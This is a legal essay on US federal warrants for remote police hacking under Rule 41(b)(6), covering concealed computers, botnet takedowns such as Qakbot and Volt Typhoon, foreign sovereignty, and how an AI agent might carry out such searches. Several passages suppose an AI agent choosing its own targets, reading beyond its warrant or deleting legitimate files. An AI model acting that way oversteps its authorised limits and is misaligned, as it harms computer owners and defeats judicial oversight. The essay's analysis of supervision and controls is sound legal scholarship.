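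Under Rule 41(b)(6)(A), a magistrate judge can issue a warrant to "use remote access to search electronic storage media" inside or outside the judge's district if two conditions are met. The judge must sit in a district where "activities related to a crime may have occurred", which usually means the district where the investigation is under way. The district where the computer or its data is located must also have "been concealed through technological means". Rule 41(b)(6)(B) separately covers damaged computers in five or more districts.

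In the committee's main example, investigators know a suspect's email address but not where the suspect is. They send an email that installs software on the device that receives it, and the software returns the device's real IP address. They can then proceed in the ordinary way, as investigators did in the Playpen cases, using IP addresses to identify suspects and then searching their homes.

The wording covers only locations that someone has *concealed*, not every unknown location. A server behind Tor or a VPN clearly qualifies, but a file that a cloud company has moved between data centres probably does not, because nobody has hidden it. The same problem arises when an AI agent moves from a Tor server to an office computer with a private network address. The agent may not know where the office is, but nobody has concealed its location, so the ground that supported the warrant for the server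 may not extend to the office computer.

The rule also speaks of searching, seizing and copying. It does not mention deleting or changing anything.

### What the drafters left undecided

The committee expressly left courts to decide how specifically a warrant must describe the computer. Its report described a case in which "the warrant sufficiently describes the computer to be searched" and only the district is unknown. The amendment therefore determines which judge may hear the application but does not define an adequate description. Many critics had assumed that using a VPN would be enough to justify a search. To correct them, the committee changed the heading of Rule 41(b) from "Authority to Issue a Warrant" to "Venue for a Warrant Application" and stated in its explanatory note that the constitutional requirements still apply.

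That assumption fits a suspect's email account or a site's login page better than an AI agent. An agent inside a criminal's network finds computers that nobody has described, and the amendment does not address them.

Several commenters on the amendment objected that a computer at an unknown location might be in another country, and that a US court should not authorize a search that violated that country's sovereignty. The committee listed this objection but did not answer it separately. Its general reply to critics was that their concerns were about the substantive limits on searches, which the amendment did not change.

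In the same report, the committee handled a similar problem more carefully. When it changed the rules on sending criminal summonses to foreign companies, it decided not to require a judge's prior approval for unusual methods of delivery, partly so that judges would never have to approve in advance something that broke another country's law. A judge who signs a warrant under Rule 41(b)(6)(A) may unknowingly approve a search that breaks another country's law.

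In 2013 the Justice Department said that the amendment would not authorize searches in other countries. It said that if a computer turned out to be abroad, the warrant would have no legal effect there, but having one would help to show that the search was reasonable. The amendment's wording is consistent with this, since it refers to a concealed "district" and a computer in Brazil is not in any US district. But an officer cannot tell beforehand whether the warrant will have any effect, and the law professor Ahmed Ghappour has warned that such searches will often reach computers in other countries.

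### Probable cause and the machines found along the way

An officer who wants to use an AI agent must satisfy Rule 41 and the Fourth Amendment, just as an officer with a conventional hacking tool must. Probable cause is the easiest requirement to meet when the target is known. The judge must find a "fair probability" that the place to be searched contains evidence of a crime, and that finding doesn't depend on which tool the officer uses. For example, the officer has a strong case if a gang's laptop contains the .onion name of its control server and infected machines have been contacting that name.

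The .onion name also solves much of the specificity problem, because only a server that holds the matching secret key can receive connections to it. It therefore identifies the target better than an email address does, since several people can open the same email account on several devices.

Searching a machine that the agent discovers on the way is much harder to justify. Nobody has any evidence about that machine when the officer applies for the warrant. There may be good evidence by the time the agent reaches it, for example that the control server takes its orders from there, but no judge has considered it. Warrants exist so that a judge assesses the evidence, instead of the people conducting the search. Finding something incriminating afterwards does not make up for the lack of a judge's assessment, because a search cannot be "made legal by what it turns up", a phrase the Supreme Court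 quoted in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026).

*Chatrie* is the closest the Court has come to addressing who may choose targets during a search. Police in Virginia investigating a credit union robbery got a warrant requiring Google to hand over phone location data in stages. They first received anonymous data for every phone within 150 metres over one hour. They then chose some of those phones, got two hours of data on each, and finally chose which users Google should name. The warrant included very little about how they would make these choices. Chatrie, the defendant, argued that it left too much to the police, and the government argued that their discretion was reasonable. In June 2026 the Court held that obtaining the data was a search, but it left the dispute about discretion to the appeals court.

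A ruling against the Virginia police would make it very hard to defend a warrant that let an AI agent pick its own targets. A ruling for them would leave open whether such a warrant is valid, because the police were choosing among phones their warrant already covered, those inside a circle drawn around the credit union. An agent that follows a connection out of a server is choosing a machine that no warrant has described.

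When an agent reaches a new machine, the simplest option is to make it stop while an officer asks for another warrant. Rule 41 lets a judge act on information received by telephone or other reliable electronic means, so this need not take long. It works for one or two machines but not for hundreds at once.

An officer could also ask for an anticipatory warrant, which takes effect only if a stated event occurs. The judge must find it probable both that the event will happen and that the search will then produce evidence. Smith rejected this idea in 2013 because the event would have been the FBI installing its software, which itself needed a warrant. An agent that already has a valid warrant for the control server is in a better position. That warrant might extend to "the computer from which the server's administrator logs in", if the agent finds such a computer and the judge already has grounds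 to expect one. A warrant for "any connected computer" would almost certainly be too vague. The warrant would also need a territorial basis for searching the administrator's computer, which Rule 41(b)(6)(A) provides only if that computer's location is concealed. No court appears to have ruled on a warrant of this kind for an AI agent.

### What the judge needs to know about the agent

Rule 41 does not require an officer to tell the judge that software will choose the steps of the search. The government can also cite *Dalia v. United States* (1979), in which the Supreme Court held that officers generally decide how to carry out a warrant. A judge had approved a hidden microphone in an office, and the FBI did not need separate approval to break in and plant it. On that reasoning, an officer need not tell the judge which software flaw the agent will try first, or that the agent will make the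 choice.

But *Dalia* is about how officers carry out a search, and an agent may also affect what they search. If the agent can add machines to its own list of targets, its choices determine the warrant's reach, and the judge cannot assess that reach without knowing that the agent has this freedom. An officer who does not tell the judge also risks losing the warrant. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a warrant can fail if the affidavit contained a deliberate or reckless falsehood that mattered to probable cause, and lower courts have applied the same reasoning to omitted facts.

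Smith's order gives a fair idea of what a careful judge would ask. He wanted to know how the software would find the right computer and how the FBI would keep it off the wrong ones, and he did not accept an assurance that it was "designed" to do so. A statement that an AI agent "has instructions to stay within the warrant" is the same kind of assurance, because the agent may misread its instructions or fail to follow them. It would be more informative to say which machines the agent can reach, whether a separate program blocks the rest, who can halt the agent, and how often it went outside its limits in tests.

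Judges have little guidance on any of this. The Trump administration's AI policy framework of March 2026 does not mention the Fourth Amendment, as The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* (2026) points out. Courts often seal applications, so one judge may never see how another dealt with a similar request. A judge can still require the officer who signed the affidavit to appear and answer questions under oath.

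### Time limits and notice

A warrant under Rule 41 must set a deadline of no more than 14 days for seizing or copying the data, but the limit does not apply to studying it later, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure*. This is enough for a brief operation that identifies a server and copies its files, but it is a poor fit for an agent that stays inside a server to see who logs in, which looks more like the 30 days of monitoring that Smith refused. Warrants for tracking devices can last up to 45 days, but they again require the device to be installed in the judge's district. Judges can also object to the length of a search itself. Techdirt's *Court Shuts Down Federal Officers Who Wanted To Run A Stingray Device* (July 2026) reported that a court had stopped federal officers from conducting a month-long search with a cell-site simulator, which imitates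 a phone tower to locate phones.

Officers must also search in the daytime unless the judge finds good cause for another hour. The rule defines daytime as 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. "according to local time". Officers don't know the local time at a concealed location, so they should ask for permission to search at any hour and give that as the reason.

After the search, the officer must make "reasonable efforts" to give a copy of the warrant and a receipt to the person whose property was searched or who possessed the information. The officer may use any method, including an electronic one, that is reasonably likely to reach that person. The judge can allow a delay only where a statute permits it. Critics of the amendment objected that reasonable efforts might produce no notice. The committee replied that it had matched the rules for physical searches as closely as it could.

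Because of the word "or", telling the hosting company may be enough when a criminal rents the server, since the company possessed the information. The criminal might then not be told. The committee rejected a proposal to require notice to both, reasoning that police who seize files from a business do not have to notify each customer named in them.

Giving notice is harder when an AI agent enters a stranger's computer by mistake. The duty to notify applies because that person's property has been searched, but the officer may have only an IP address. A message left on the computer would look like a scam. The internet provider can usually identify the customer, so the officer could send the notice by post if the provider is in the United States.

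An agent can make the warrant paperwork more complete. The officer has to record the exact date and time of the search and return the warrant to the judge with an inventory, which in electronic searches may describe only the storage media. An agent can log every machine it entered, every file it opened and the time of each step. No rule requires such a log, but if the officer attaches one, the judge can compare what the agent did with what the warrant allowed.

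In the invented case, the police unit could apply for a warrant for the control server in any federal district where the gang's activities may have occurred, such as one where a victim received a fraudulent email. The application would identify the server by its .onion address and ask for permission to copy its IP address and files at any hour within 14 days. It should explain that the agent will first probe the server, break in if that fails, and stop if it reaches any other machine. Rule 41(b)(6)(A) is probably not the right basis for a warrant to search the 400 infected computers, because the unit already has their IP addresses and nobody has concealed them.

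### Whether an officer is "present and acting"

Section 3105 allows only officers to execute a warrant. Others can help only at the request of an officer who is "present and acting". According to training material from FLETC, the federal government's training centres for law enforcement, state and local police can help as long as the federal agent stays in charge.

The section regulates persons, and the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in *Amazon v. Perplexity* suggests that an AI agent is a tool. On that view, the agent is like a drill that officers use to open a safe, not a helper who needs an officer's supervision. The issue is whether the officer is the one executing the warrant.

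A supervised agent should pass this test if an officer starts it, watches its steps as they happen, approves any move into a new machine and can halt it at once. The officer is then at the place from which the search is being conducted and is making the important decisions. If section 3105 required the officer to be with the target computer, Rule 41(b)(6) would be pointless, because an officer conducting a remote search never is.

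It is less clear whether an unsupervised agent passes. Its defenders can point to Playpen, where the code ran automatically on thousands of computers and no officer watched each one. They can also cite *United States v. Bach* (2002), in which the federal appeals court covering Minnesota upheld a search of an email account by Yahoo's technicians, holding that the Fourth Amendment did not require an officer to be present.

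Neither example fits an agent well. The Playpen code did the same thing on every computer, so the FBI had made all the decisions before anyone logged in. An agent makes decisions while it runs, and if the officer is absent, no officer is making them. In *Bach*, technicians retrieved data from their own company's servers without hacking anything. Congress later provided, in 18 U.S.C. 2703(g), that no officer need be present when a service provider hands over data under a warrant. It has made no such exception for hacking, which suggests that the ordinary requirement of an officer's presence still applies.

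Under Rule 41, a judge issues the warrant to an officer, and "an officer present during the execution" must prepare the inventory. An officer who reads the log the next morning can prepare an inventory but was not present in any ordinary sense. The best reading is that an agent may carry out a step unattended if the officer has fixed it in advance, such as copying a listed folder, but an officer must be on duty whenever the agent can choose where to go next.

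Section 3105 plainly covers people at a contractor or AI developer, so they are in a weaker legal position than the software. If a contractor's engineers restart the agent or change its instructions during the search, they are taking part in it. An officer must have asked for their help and must be present while they give it, which should at least mean being connected and in charge. An engineer who takes over while the officer is asleep would probably be breaking the law.

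The FBI has not said how it would meet these requirements. In its September 2026 Cyber Strategy, the FBI promises to "rapidly adopt agentic AI" to scale up defence and disruption, and says AI-enabled tools will speed up work that "remains under human review and legal controls". Human review could mean approving each step or reading a summary a week later. Only close supervision during the search would clearly satisfy section 3105.

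### Whether hacking should need a stricter warrant

The requirements so far are those of an ordinary search warrant, but some lawyers think hacking should require more. In *Government Hacking*, Jonathan Mayer argues that hacking is inherently a search under the Fourth Amendment, and that courts should revive the "super-warrant" for police hacking. A super-warrant adds conditions like the Wiretap Act conditions that Smith applied to the camera. Mayer also reviewed unsealed court filings and found the government's compliance with existing procedures "spotty".

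Courts could apply the wiretap standards to these warrants without waiting for Congress, as they did with secret video surveillance. The appeals court for Texas called such surveillance "potentially indiscriminate" when it adopted those standards, and that description fits software that can read a whole computer and switch on its camera. It fits an AI agent even better, because an agent has to read files to decide what to do next and so will see much that is unrelated to the crime. To meet the duty to limit collection, officers would have to decide beforehand what the agent may open and what it must discard. They would also have to show that other methods would fail, so they could not use an agent merely because it is quick.

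The argument for requiring a super-warrant is weaker for code that returns only an IP address, which reveals much less than a wiretap. A super-warrant would also slow down the searches that most often need to be fast. A sensible compromise might require a super-warrant for an agent that can read files freely or stay inside a computer, and an ordinary warrant for a single step that reveals a location.

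Commenters asked the rules committee in 2014 and 2015 to add wiretap-style conditions, and it declined. It largely accepted the government's argument that the amendment was modest, since police already conducted remote searches when they knew the district and probable cause still applied, and that the alternative was worse. The committee gave the example of hackers who use anonymizing software to attack the New York Stock Exchange. Under the old rule, no court could have issued a warrant to search their computers, so the government might have searched without one and claimed an emergency. The committee preferred that a judge review the request first. It added that opponents at its hearings had offered no alternative except the hope that Congress might act.

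The dissenting member thought the change was not procedural, because it would let judges decide central questions of privacy after hearing only from the government, and defence lawyers could not respond until long after the search. The majority answered that judges had always issued warrants for homes in that way. This is a good answer for a search of one house but less convincing for Playpen, where a single unopposed application led to thousands of searches. An agent that can pick further targets would increase the number of searches per application.

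The committee was right that officers need a judge they can ask for a warrant, but the value of a judge's review depends on what the judge knows, and the amendment did nothing to improve that. Bercovitz proposes that Congress pass a statute on police hacking that takes its definition from Rule 41(b)(6) and the Wiretap Act and sets standards to protect privacy. The amendments that the Advisory Committee on Criminal Rules (2026) proposed in May concern matters such as subpoenas, pleas and sentencing, not Rule 41. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Greg Casar have asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review how federal police hack Americans' devices, according to Law360's *Dems Seek GAO Review Of Federal Agencies Hacking Americans*.

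## Changing or deleting things on many machines at once

An officer who copies a file leaves the owner with everything they had before, unlike one who deletes a program or changes a setting. The FBI has deleted programs and changed settings on hundreds or thousands of computers at a time under single warrants. Most of the owners were crime victims who learned of it afterwards. Nearly all of these operations were against botnets.

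### How a botnet takedown works

A botnet is a group of computers infected with the same malicious program, which lets hackers control them together, normally without the owners' knowledge. Hackers use botnets to send spam, hide the source of other attacks, or spread ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

The infected machines need to get their orders from somewhere. Many botnets use a control server that the malware contacts at regular intervals. In one version of PlugX, malware that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used, the server's IP address is written into the program, according to the FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*. Anyone who controls that address can therefore send commands to every machine that makes contact. A takedown usually has four steps:

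1. Investigators study the malware to learn which commands it accepts and how it encrypts its messages.
2. They take over the control server, or redirect the infected machines to a server of their own.
3. When a machine makes contact, they send it a command in the malware's own format.
4. The malware runs the command and deletes itself or cuts its link to the hackers.

The police do not have to find a new way into the computers, because the hackers have already made one. The command does nothing on a computer without the malware, since no program there would act on it.

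In some botnets, the infected machines pass commands to one another instead of receiving them from a central server. Investigators can disrupt these botnets by sending out false routing information, so that the machines connect only to a dead-end server called a sinkhole. The FBI did this to the Kelihos botnet, as the Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) describes. A sinkhole blocks the hackers' commands but usually leaves the malware in place.

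### The rule for damaged computers

The 2016 amendment that allowed warrants for concealed computers also added Rule 41(b)(6)(B), which covers botnets. The same judges can issue the warrant, and one warrant can cover machines across the country. The investigation must concern a violation of section 1030(a)(5), the part of the CFAA on damaging computers. The machines must be protected computers that someone has "damaged without authorization" and must be in five or more federal districts. The warrant is available even if nobody has concealed the machines' locations.

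The Justice Department asked for this rule because a large botnet can have victims in all 94 districts, and it said that coordinating 94 simultaneous warrants would be impossible in practice. The conditions are easy to meet. The FBI has argued in its warrant applications that installing malware is itself damage because it impairs the machine's integrity, so any infected computer would qualify.

The rule is written in terms of federal districts, so it gives no obvious authority over a machine in another country. The FBI accordingly sought authority only over computers in the United States in the Exchange, Qakbot, Volt Typhoon and PlugX cases.

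### The operations and the machines abroad

In early 2021 hackers used previously unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange, email software that many organisations run on their own servers. They left behind web shells, small scripts that let them control a server remotely. The attacks may have affected at least 60,000 customers worldwide. Many owners removed the scripts, but hundreds remained on servers in the United States at the end of March. In April the FBI obtained a 14-day warrant, copied each remaining web shell that one early hacking group had installed, and sent the server a command to delete it. The Justice Department acknowledged in its announcement that the FBI had not repaired the flaws or looked for other malware.

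The warrant papers attached to the Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021) describe the servers as "presumptively" in the United States. The FBI inferred their location from domain registration records and IP address databases, which sometimes list the wrong country. A few of the servers may therefore have been abroad, and the unsealed papers mention no foreign government's consent.

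The Qakbot operation of August 2023 was much larger. In its warrant application, the Justice Department (2023) said about 700,000 computers were infected, about 200,000 of them in the United States. Some of the infected computers, known as Tier 1 servers, relayed messages between the others and the hackers' own servers abroad. The FBI had the botnet's encryption keys. It planned to tell the Tier 1 servers to replace part of the malware with a module the FBI had written, which would lock the hackers out and send all traffic to an FBI server. When the other infected computers next made contact, normally within four minutes, that server would tell them to download an uninstaller.

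The application requested authority over US computers only, but stated that victims "throughout the world" would download the file. The Justice Department's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* confirmed that computers "in the United States and elsewhere" had received the instruction. Up to 500,000 of the infected machines were therefore outside the warrant. Since the FBI believed only that "some" Tier 1 machines were in the United States, its replacement module probably also went to computers abroad.

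The announcement, reproduced in Flashpoint's *COURT DOC* (2023), named France, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Romania and Latvia as taking part. Those governments may have consented to changes on machines in their own territory, but they could not consent for other countries. The application does not identify the authority that covered victims elsewhere. Whether a helpful deletion breaches another state's sovereignty is a separate dispute in international law.

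Volt Typhoon, a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese government, hid its attacks behind the KV botnet, made up mostly of old Cisco and Netgear routers in homes and small offices. In December 2023 the FBI obtained authority to delete the botnet's malware from hundreds of infected routers and make reinfection harder. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* limited the operation to routers in the United States, so no other government had to consent. But the KV botnet was worldwide, and Timothy Edgar (2024) points out in *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices* that the remaining infected machines may allow a botnet to re-form.

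The most recent operation was against Gootloader, malware that criminals used to get into computers and then sell the access to ransomware gangs. On November 12, 2026, the Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) announced that the malware had been removed from over 100 servers, including hacked websites that ran on WordPress publishing software. It had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018. The announcement doesn't break down the servers by country, but an official credited both "court authorization" and international partners, so foreign police may have cleaned some of them under their own law. The operation was coordinated with Operation Endgame, a multinational police campaign against malware.

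Cooperation of this kind is the cleanest way to deal with machines abroad, because each state can act under its own law. But hosting countries' consent is "far from guaranteed", according to *Exploring Law Enforcement Hacking as a Tool Against Transnational Cyber Crime* (Wilde and Landi, 2024), and nobody can ask for it when the machine's country is unknown.

### Whether "seize or copy" includes "delete"

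Rule 41(b)(6) allows a warrant "to seize or copy electronically stored information" but does not mention deletion. The government argues that deleting malware is a way of seizing it, and the FBI set out this argument most fully in the Volt Typhoon affidavit.

Officers may seize property that someone used to commit a crime. The hackers used both the malware and the routers, so the FBI treated both as seizable. The owners' innocence did not matter, because the Supreme Court held in *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978) that police can get a warrant to search the premises of people they do not suspect. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the Court defined a seizure as a "meaningful interference" with someone's possession of property, and deleting a file or blocking a connection interferes with possession. The FBI added that it could have physically collected the routers, which would have been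 far more intrusive.

The weak point is the use of *Jacobsen*. Its definition of a seizure determines when the Fourth Amendment regulates what officers have done. It does not follow that a warrant to seize property permits every kind of interference with it. A warrant to seize a suspect's car would not normally allow officers to burn it, even though burning it would interfere with the suspect's possession.

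The argument also fits some operations less well than others. In the Exchange case, the FBI copied each web shell before deleting it, which resembles an ordinary seizure because the FBI ended up with the script and the server no longer had it. The PlugX warrant of December 2024 listed only steps for deleting the malware, with none for keeping a copy. Other operations changed how a device worked. In the Moobot case of 2024, the Justice Department altered routers' firewall rules to block remote management, and in April 2026 it announced that the FBI had reset the internet settings of hacked TP-Link routers. The Qakbot operation went furthest, because the FBI installed new software on victims' machines.

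The FBI pointed out in the Volt Typhoon affidavit that the rules committee had expected investigators to install software remotely on many victims' computers. But the committee was describing how officers would search for and seize information, not how they would repair a computer. The committee also treated the amendment as a rule about which judge may hear an application, so it is hard to read it as granting a new power to repair computers.

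Edgar, who teaches cybersecurity and digital privacy at Brown University and Harvard Law School, argues that the warrants misuse a procedure designed for criminal investigation to authorize cybersecurity work on victims' devices. He adds that Congress has not specifically authorized this work. One judge, who hears only from the government, decides whether there is probable cause, and that standard has little to do with whether the operation is technically safe. Edgar also asks what would stop officers from deleting file-sharing software if they may delete any code that they say someone used in a crime.

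Defenders of the Exchange operation saw it as an ordinary search. Just Security's *We're From the Government, We're Here to Help* described it as searching for evidence of a crime and seizing that evidence where it could be found. Joel Schwarz, a former privacy officer of the National Counterterrorism Center, called the operation's legal basis questionable in *The FBI's New Malware Eradication Service Is on Thin Legal Ice*.

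The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service says these warrants fall under Rule 41's existing power to seize property used in a crime. It reports that a judge approved an application to remove malware and block remote access in the case of Cyclops Blink, a botnet that prosecutors attributed to Russian military intelligence. It also describes another route, civil injunctions against fraud and unlawful interception, which the Justice Department used in 2014 to disrupt the Gameover Zeus botnet. A later bill would have extended the fraud injunction to hacking that damaged at least 100 computers in a year. Congress could also write a law specifically for these operations, as Japan did in 2025 for police who neutralize attackers' servers.

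The government has the stronger argument when officers copy a malicious file and then delete it. Its case is much weaker when they change settings or install software, however useful the result. This matters because section 1030(f) exempts only "lawfully authorized" activity, so officers who go beyond what a warrant can permit may lose the exemption. A higher court may not settle the issue soon, because the foreign hackers behind these botnets rarely stand trial in the United States and so seldom challenge the warrant, and owners have little reason to sue over the removal of malware.

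### What a judge can check in a fixed command

The judges in the Exchange and PlugX cases could see what they were approving. The Exchange affidavit included a sample command, the Windows instruction to delete a file followed by the web shell's location. Only the file name varied between servers. For PlugX, the FBI described five steps: delete the malware's files, delete the settings that start it with the computer, create a temporary script, stop the program, and run the script to remove the program, its folder and the script itself. A judge who does not write code could ask a programmer whether those steps would affect anything else.

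A fixed command also makes testing more informative. The FBI tested the Volt Typhoon command on every type of Cisco and Netgear router it had found in the botnet. It then sent the same command to the real routers, so a successful test on one model was good evidence about other routers of that model.

These checks still relied heavily on the FBI's own account. Just Security wrote that an external expert had validated the method in the Exchange case, but the affidavit mentions only an FBI evaluation and "a related briefing to an outside expert". Edgar proposes that courts have access to independent technical advice, and that the government audit each operation and report any mistakes to the court. He acknowledges that the operations so far have apparently had no bad consequences. According to CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, technologists had warned the rules committee that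 collateral damage was bound to happen.

### Why an agent is harder to review

An AI agent is attractive because it could do what fixed commands leave undone. The Qakbot uninstaller did not remove ransomware that had arrived through the botnet, and the FBI said it would not touch other malware on the Volt Typhoon routers. Some infections also differ from one machine to the next. Gootloader's administrator used plugins, themes, injected posts and modified code on WordPress sites, according to the FBI's *Gootloader Malware Using SEO Poisoning and Compromised Websites to Gain Initial Access* (2026). An agent could inspect each site, work out which changes the hackers had made, and reverse them.

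If a warrant tells an agent to "remove the malware", the agent would have to decide what counts as malicious after the judge has signed. In the Exchange case, the FBI made that decision before it applied for the warrant, and the judge could see the resulting list of files. An agent may delete an unusual but legitimate script that a shop's only programmer wrote ten years ago. It would also have to read many more of the owner's files to decide, whereas the FBI told the courts that its fixed commands would not collect the contents of victims' files.

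Tests are also weaker evidence of safety for an agent than for a fixed command, because an agent may issue different commands on two similar machines. An agent that damages one machine in 500 would have about an 82% chance of getting through a test on 100 machines without damaging any. If the FBI then ran it on the 200,000 US computers in the Qakbot case, it would damage about 400. A fixed command may fail on every machine that has a configuration the tests missed, while an agent might notice the problem and stop. An agent could therefore be safer on unusual machines, but a judge would need large tests on realistic machines to know whether it is.

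Only infected machines respond to the malware's own commands, but an agent that logs in with a stolen password or exploits a flaw can change any computer it gets into, including one that was never infected.

### What would have to be fixed in advance

The simplest solution is to use the agent before applying for the warrant. The agent could study the malware on laboratory machines and write a removal command, which officers would test and include in the affidavit. The judge would then review a fixed command, as before, even though the agent wrote it.

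If the infected machines differ too much for one command, officers could ask for two warrants. Under the first, the agent would inspect each machine and copy the files it classifies as malicious, without changing anything. Officers would check its findings and apply to the judge for the second warrant with a list of proposed deletions. The FBI's PlugX application of December 2024 was for its ninth warrant since August, so repeated applications are practical. Nobody could check 200,000 separate lists, but officers could sort the machines into types and propose one command for each type.

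The hardest case is an agent that has to choose and act in one visit. For a judge to review it in a comparable way, the warrant and affidavit would have to fix at least the following:

- **The machines.** A separate program, not the agent, should confirm that a machine is infected and apply a stated rule for machines that are abroad or cannot be located.
- **What the agent may read and delete.** Deletion could be limited to files that match a digital fingerprint of known malware, with anything else reported to an officer.
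- **The commands.** The agent would choose from a written list with a few blanks, such as a file name. The Exchange warrant is a modest precedent, because its command already had a blank for the file name.
- **The way back.** The agent should copy each file before deleting it and record each changed setting so that the owner can restore it.
- **The version tested.** A developer's update to the model could make earlier test results worthless, so the agent that runs must be the one that officers tested.

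Existing warrants can already set most of the limits needed here. One attachment describes the machines, another lists the permitted acts, and a closing paragraph excludes nearly everything else. If an agent carries out the warrant, technical controls need to block the excluded acts. A judge could also allow the agent to act on 20 machines first and require a report on the results before it acts on the rest.

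An agent confined in this way could recognise a known infection and pick the right command for it, but it could not repair anything else it found, even where the technology would allow it. That is probably as much discretion as a warrant to "seize or copy" can support, and any broader power to repair strangers' computers should come from Congress.

In the invented case, Rule 41(b)(6)(B) suits the 400 infected machines much better than the rule on concealed locations, because the machines carry malware and those in the United States are probably spread over at least five districts. The police unit should deal with the control server first, so that it can send a tested command only to machines that make contact and whose addresses appear to be in the United States. Working from the list on the seized laptop would be worse. Home IP addresses change, and several devices can share one, so an agent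 might enter computers that the gang never infected. Even with the control server, the unit would depend on a database to match addresses to countries, and would have to tell the judge how often that database is wrong.

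## If the computer turns out to be abroad

A US warrant has no legal force in another country. If officers find that the computer they have entered is in Poland, for example, whether they acted lawfully depends on international law and Polish law. States agree that one country's police may not search a house in another without its government's consent, but they disagree about whether searching a computer there remotely breaks the same rule.

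### Two rules against acting on foreign territory

The *Lotus* judgment of 1927 held that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory unless international law permits it. The International Court of Justice applied this rule to the collection of evidence in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949. Mines had damaged two British warships in Albanian waters and killed 44 sailors. The Royal Navy returned without Albania's permission and swept the channel, partly to secure the mines as evidence. The Court held that the need for evidence did not justify the operation.

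The most influential attempt to apply such rules to computers is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a nonbinding work by nineteen experts. Rule 4 bars a state from conducting cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. Rule 11, on enforcement jurisdiction, lets a state enforce its law abroad only if international law specifically gives it that authority or the foreign government consents.

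A cyber operation can break Rule 4 by having sufficiently intrusive effects on another state's territory, or by interfering with or usurping an "inherently governmental function" of that state. The manual's example of usurpation is police taking over a botnet's control servers in another country to collect evidence without that country's consent. On this view, a police AI agent that copies one file from a foreign server without such consent breaks the rule even if it does no damage.

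A spy who copies a file from a computer abroad probably does not break international law, because the prevailing view is that espionage is not prohibited. Daskal thinks it unworkable for the law to treat spies and police differently based on their purpose. Police and intelligence agencies share what they collect, and an agency could call its search espionage or law enforcement, whichever suited it.

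Some governments deny that Rule 4 exists. In 2018 Jeremy Wright, then the UK's attorney general, said that international law has no specific rule against violating territorial sovereignty in cyberspace. In his view, the law prohibits only intervention, which means coercing a state in matters it is entitled to decide for itself. Copying a gang's customer list would not be intervention, because it coerces no government. But Wright was discussing sovereignty, and his speech does not clearly reject the older limit on enforcement jurisdiction in Rule 11, which a government could accept while rejecting Rule 4.

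Most states that have taken a position treat sovereignty as a rule that a cyber operation can break. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* (Haataja, 2024) lists the Netherlands, France, Austria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Iran, New Zealand, Germany and Switzerland among them. In a 2017 memorandum, the US Department of Defense leaned towards the British view that sovereignty is not such a rule, but the United States has since moved away from it.

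These states disagree about what breaks the rule. Haataja reads the French and Iranian statements as treating any unauthorized penetration of their systems as a breach, whereas New Zealand says that not every intrusion is one. The military lawyer Gary Corn, whom Daskal cites, finds the French statement more equivocal, because France says only that a penetration may be a breach. An officer who does not know which country a computer is in therefore does not know which threshold that country applies.

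### Where a remote search takes place

These rules matter only if the search takes place abroad, which is also disputed. When an officer in Ohio reads a disk in Dublin, the search could be taking place in either place.

Under the *Tallinn Manual*, the location of a search depends on where the data is "meant to be accessible from". If the owner intends at least one person in Ohio to have access, the officer acts in Ohio, wherever the data is stored. This applies to closed forums and Tor services too, even if the officer tricks someone into giving up a password. But if the officer breaks into a personal computer in Dublin that nobody in Ohio is supposed to use, the search takes place in Ireland.

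Under this test, an AI agent working on an onion service acts at home while it sends requests that any visitor could send. Once it exploits a flaw to read the server's disk, it acts wherever the server is, because the gang did not mean visitors to see the disk. The law professor Kristen Eichensehr has asked whose intention counts, the user's or that of the company that runs the service, and what happens when a user travels. An agent would have to guess the answers from what it found on the machine.

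Daskal would weigh several factors, including where the crime took place and the suspect's residence and citizenship. That works well for a fraudster in Ohio whose files are in an Irish data centre, but it doesn't help with an anonymous gang whose members' homes and nationalities are as unknown as the server's location.

### The FBI's download from Russia

In November 2000 the FBI invited two Russian hackers, Vasily Gorshkov and Alexey Ivanov, to Seattle for job interviews at a fake security company. To show their skills, the men logged in to their own servers in Russia, and software on the FBI's computers recorded their passwords. After arresting the men, agents used the passwords to download data from the servers without a warrant. They obtained a US warrant before reading the data.

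Gorshkov asked a federal judge in Seattle to exclude the evidence. The judge refused in 2001, holding that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a foreigner's computer in Russia and that Russian law did not apply to what the agents had done. But in 2002 Russia charged one of the agents with unauthorized access to computers.

The charge shows that an officer's risk of prosecution does not depend on whether the officer violated another country's sovereignty. Russia used its ordinary law against hacking, and most countries have a similar one. The UK could consistently say that a foreign officer had not violated its sovereignty and still prosecute that officer under its Computer Misuse Act. Section 1030(f) of the CFAA would not be a defence in a UK court.

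The case is weaker evidence about hidden computers because the FBI knew that the servers were in Russia and could have asked the Russian government before acting. The FBI agent does not appear to have stood trial, though travelling to Russia would have been risky for him.

### Ghappour's warning and the reply

In *Searching Places Unknown* (2017), the best-known warning about police hacking of hidden computers, Ahmed Ghappour argues that the likely result is the "greatest extraterritorial expansion of enforcement jurisdiction" in the history of US policing. People use Tor all over the world, so police who hack Tor users without knowing where they are will inevitably search foreign computers. Each such search may offend a government, break the customary rule against enforcement abroad, and expose the officers to prosecution. A state that considers itself wronged may also take countermeasures,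 which are otherwise unlawful steps that international law permits in response to a breach.

Ghappour's second point is that investigators may make decisions normally left to diplomats and senior officials. In a hacking case, an investigator may decide whether to offend another country by choosing a tool and a target, and the rules of criminal procedure do not require approval from anyone responsible for foreign policy. He wants to move such decisions to the officials best placed to make them.

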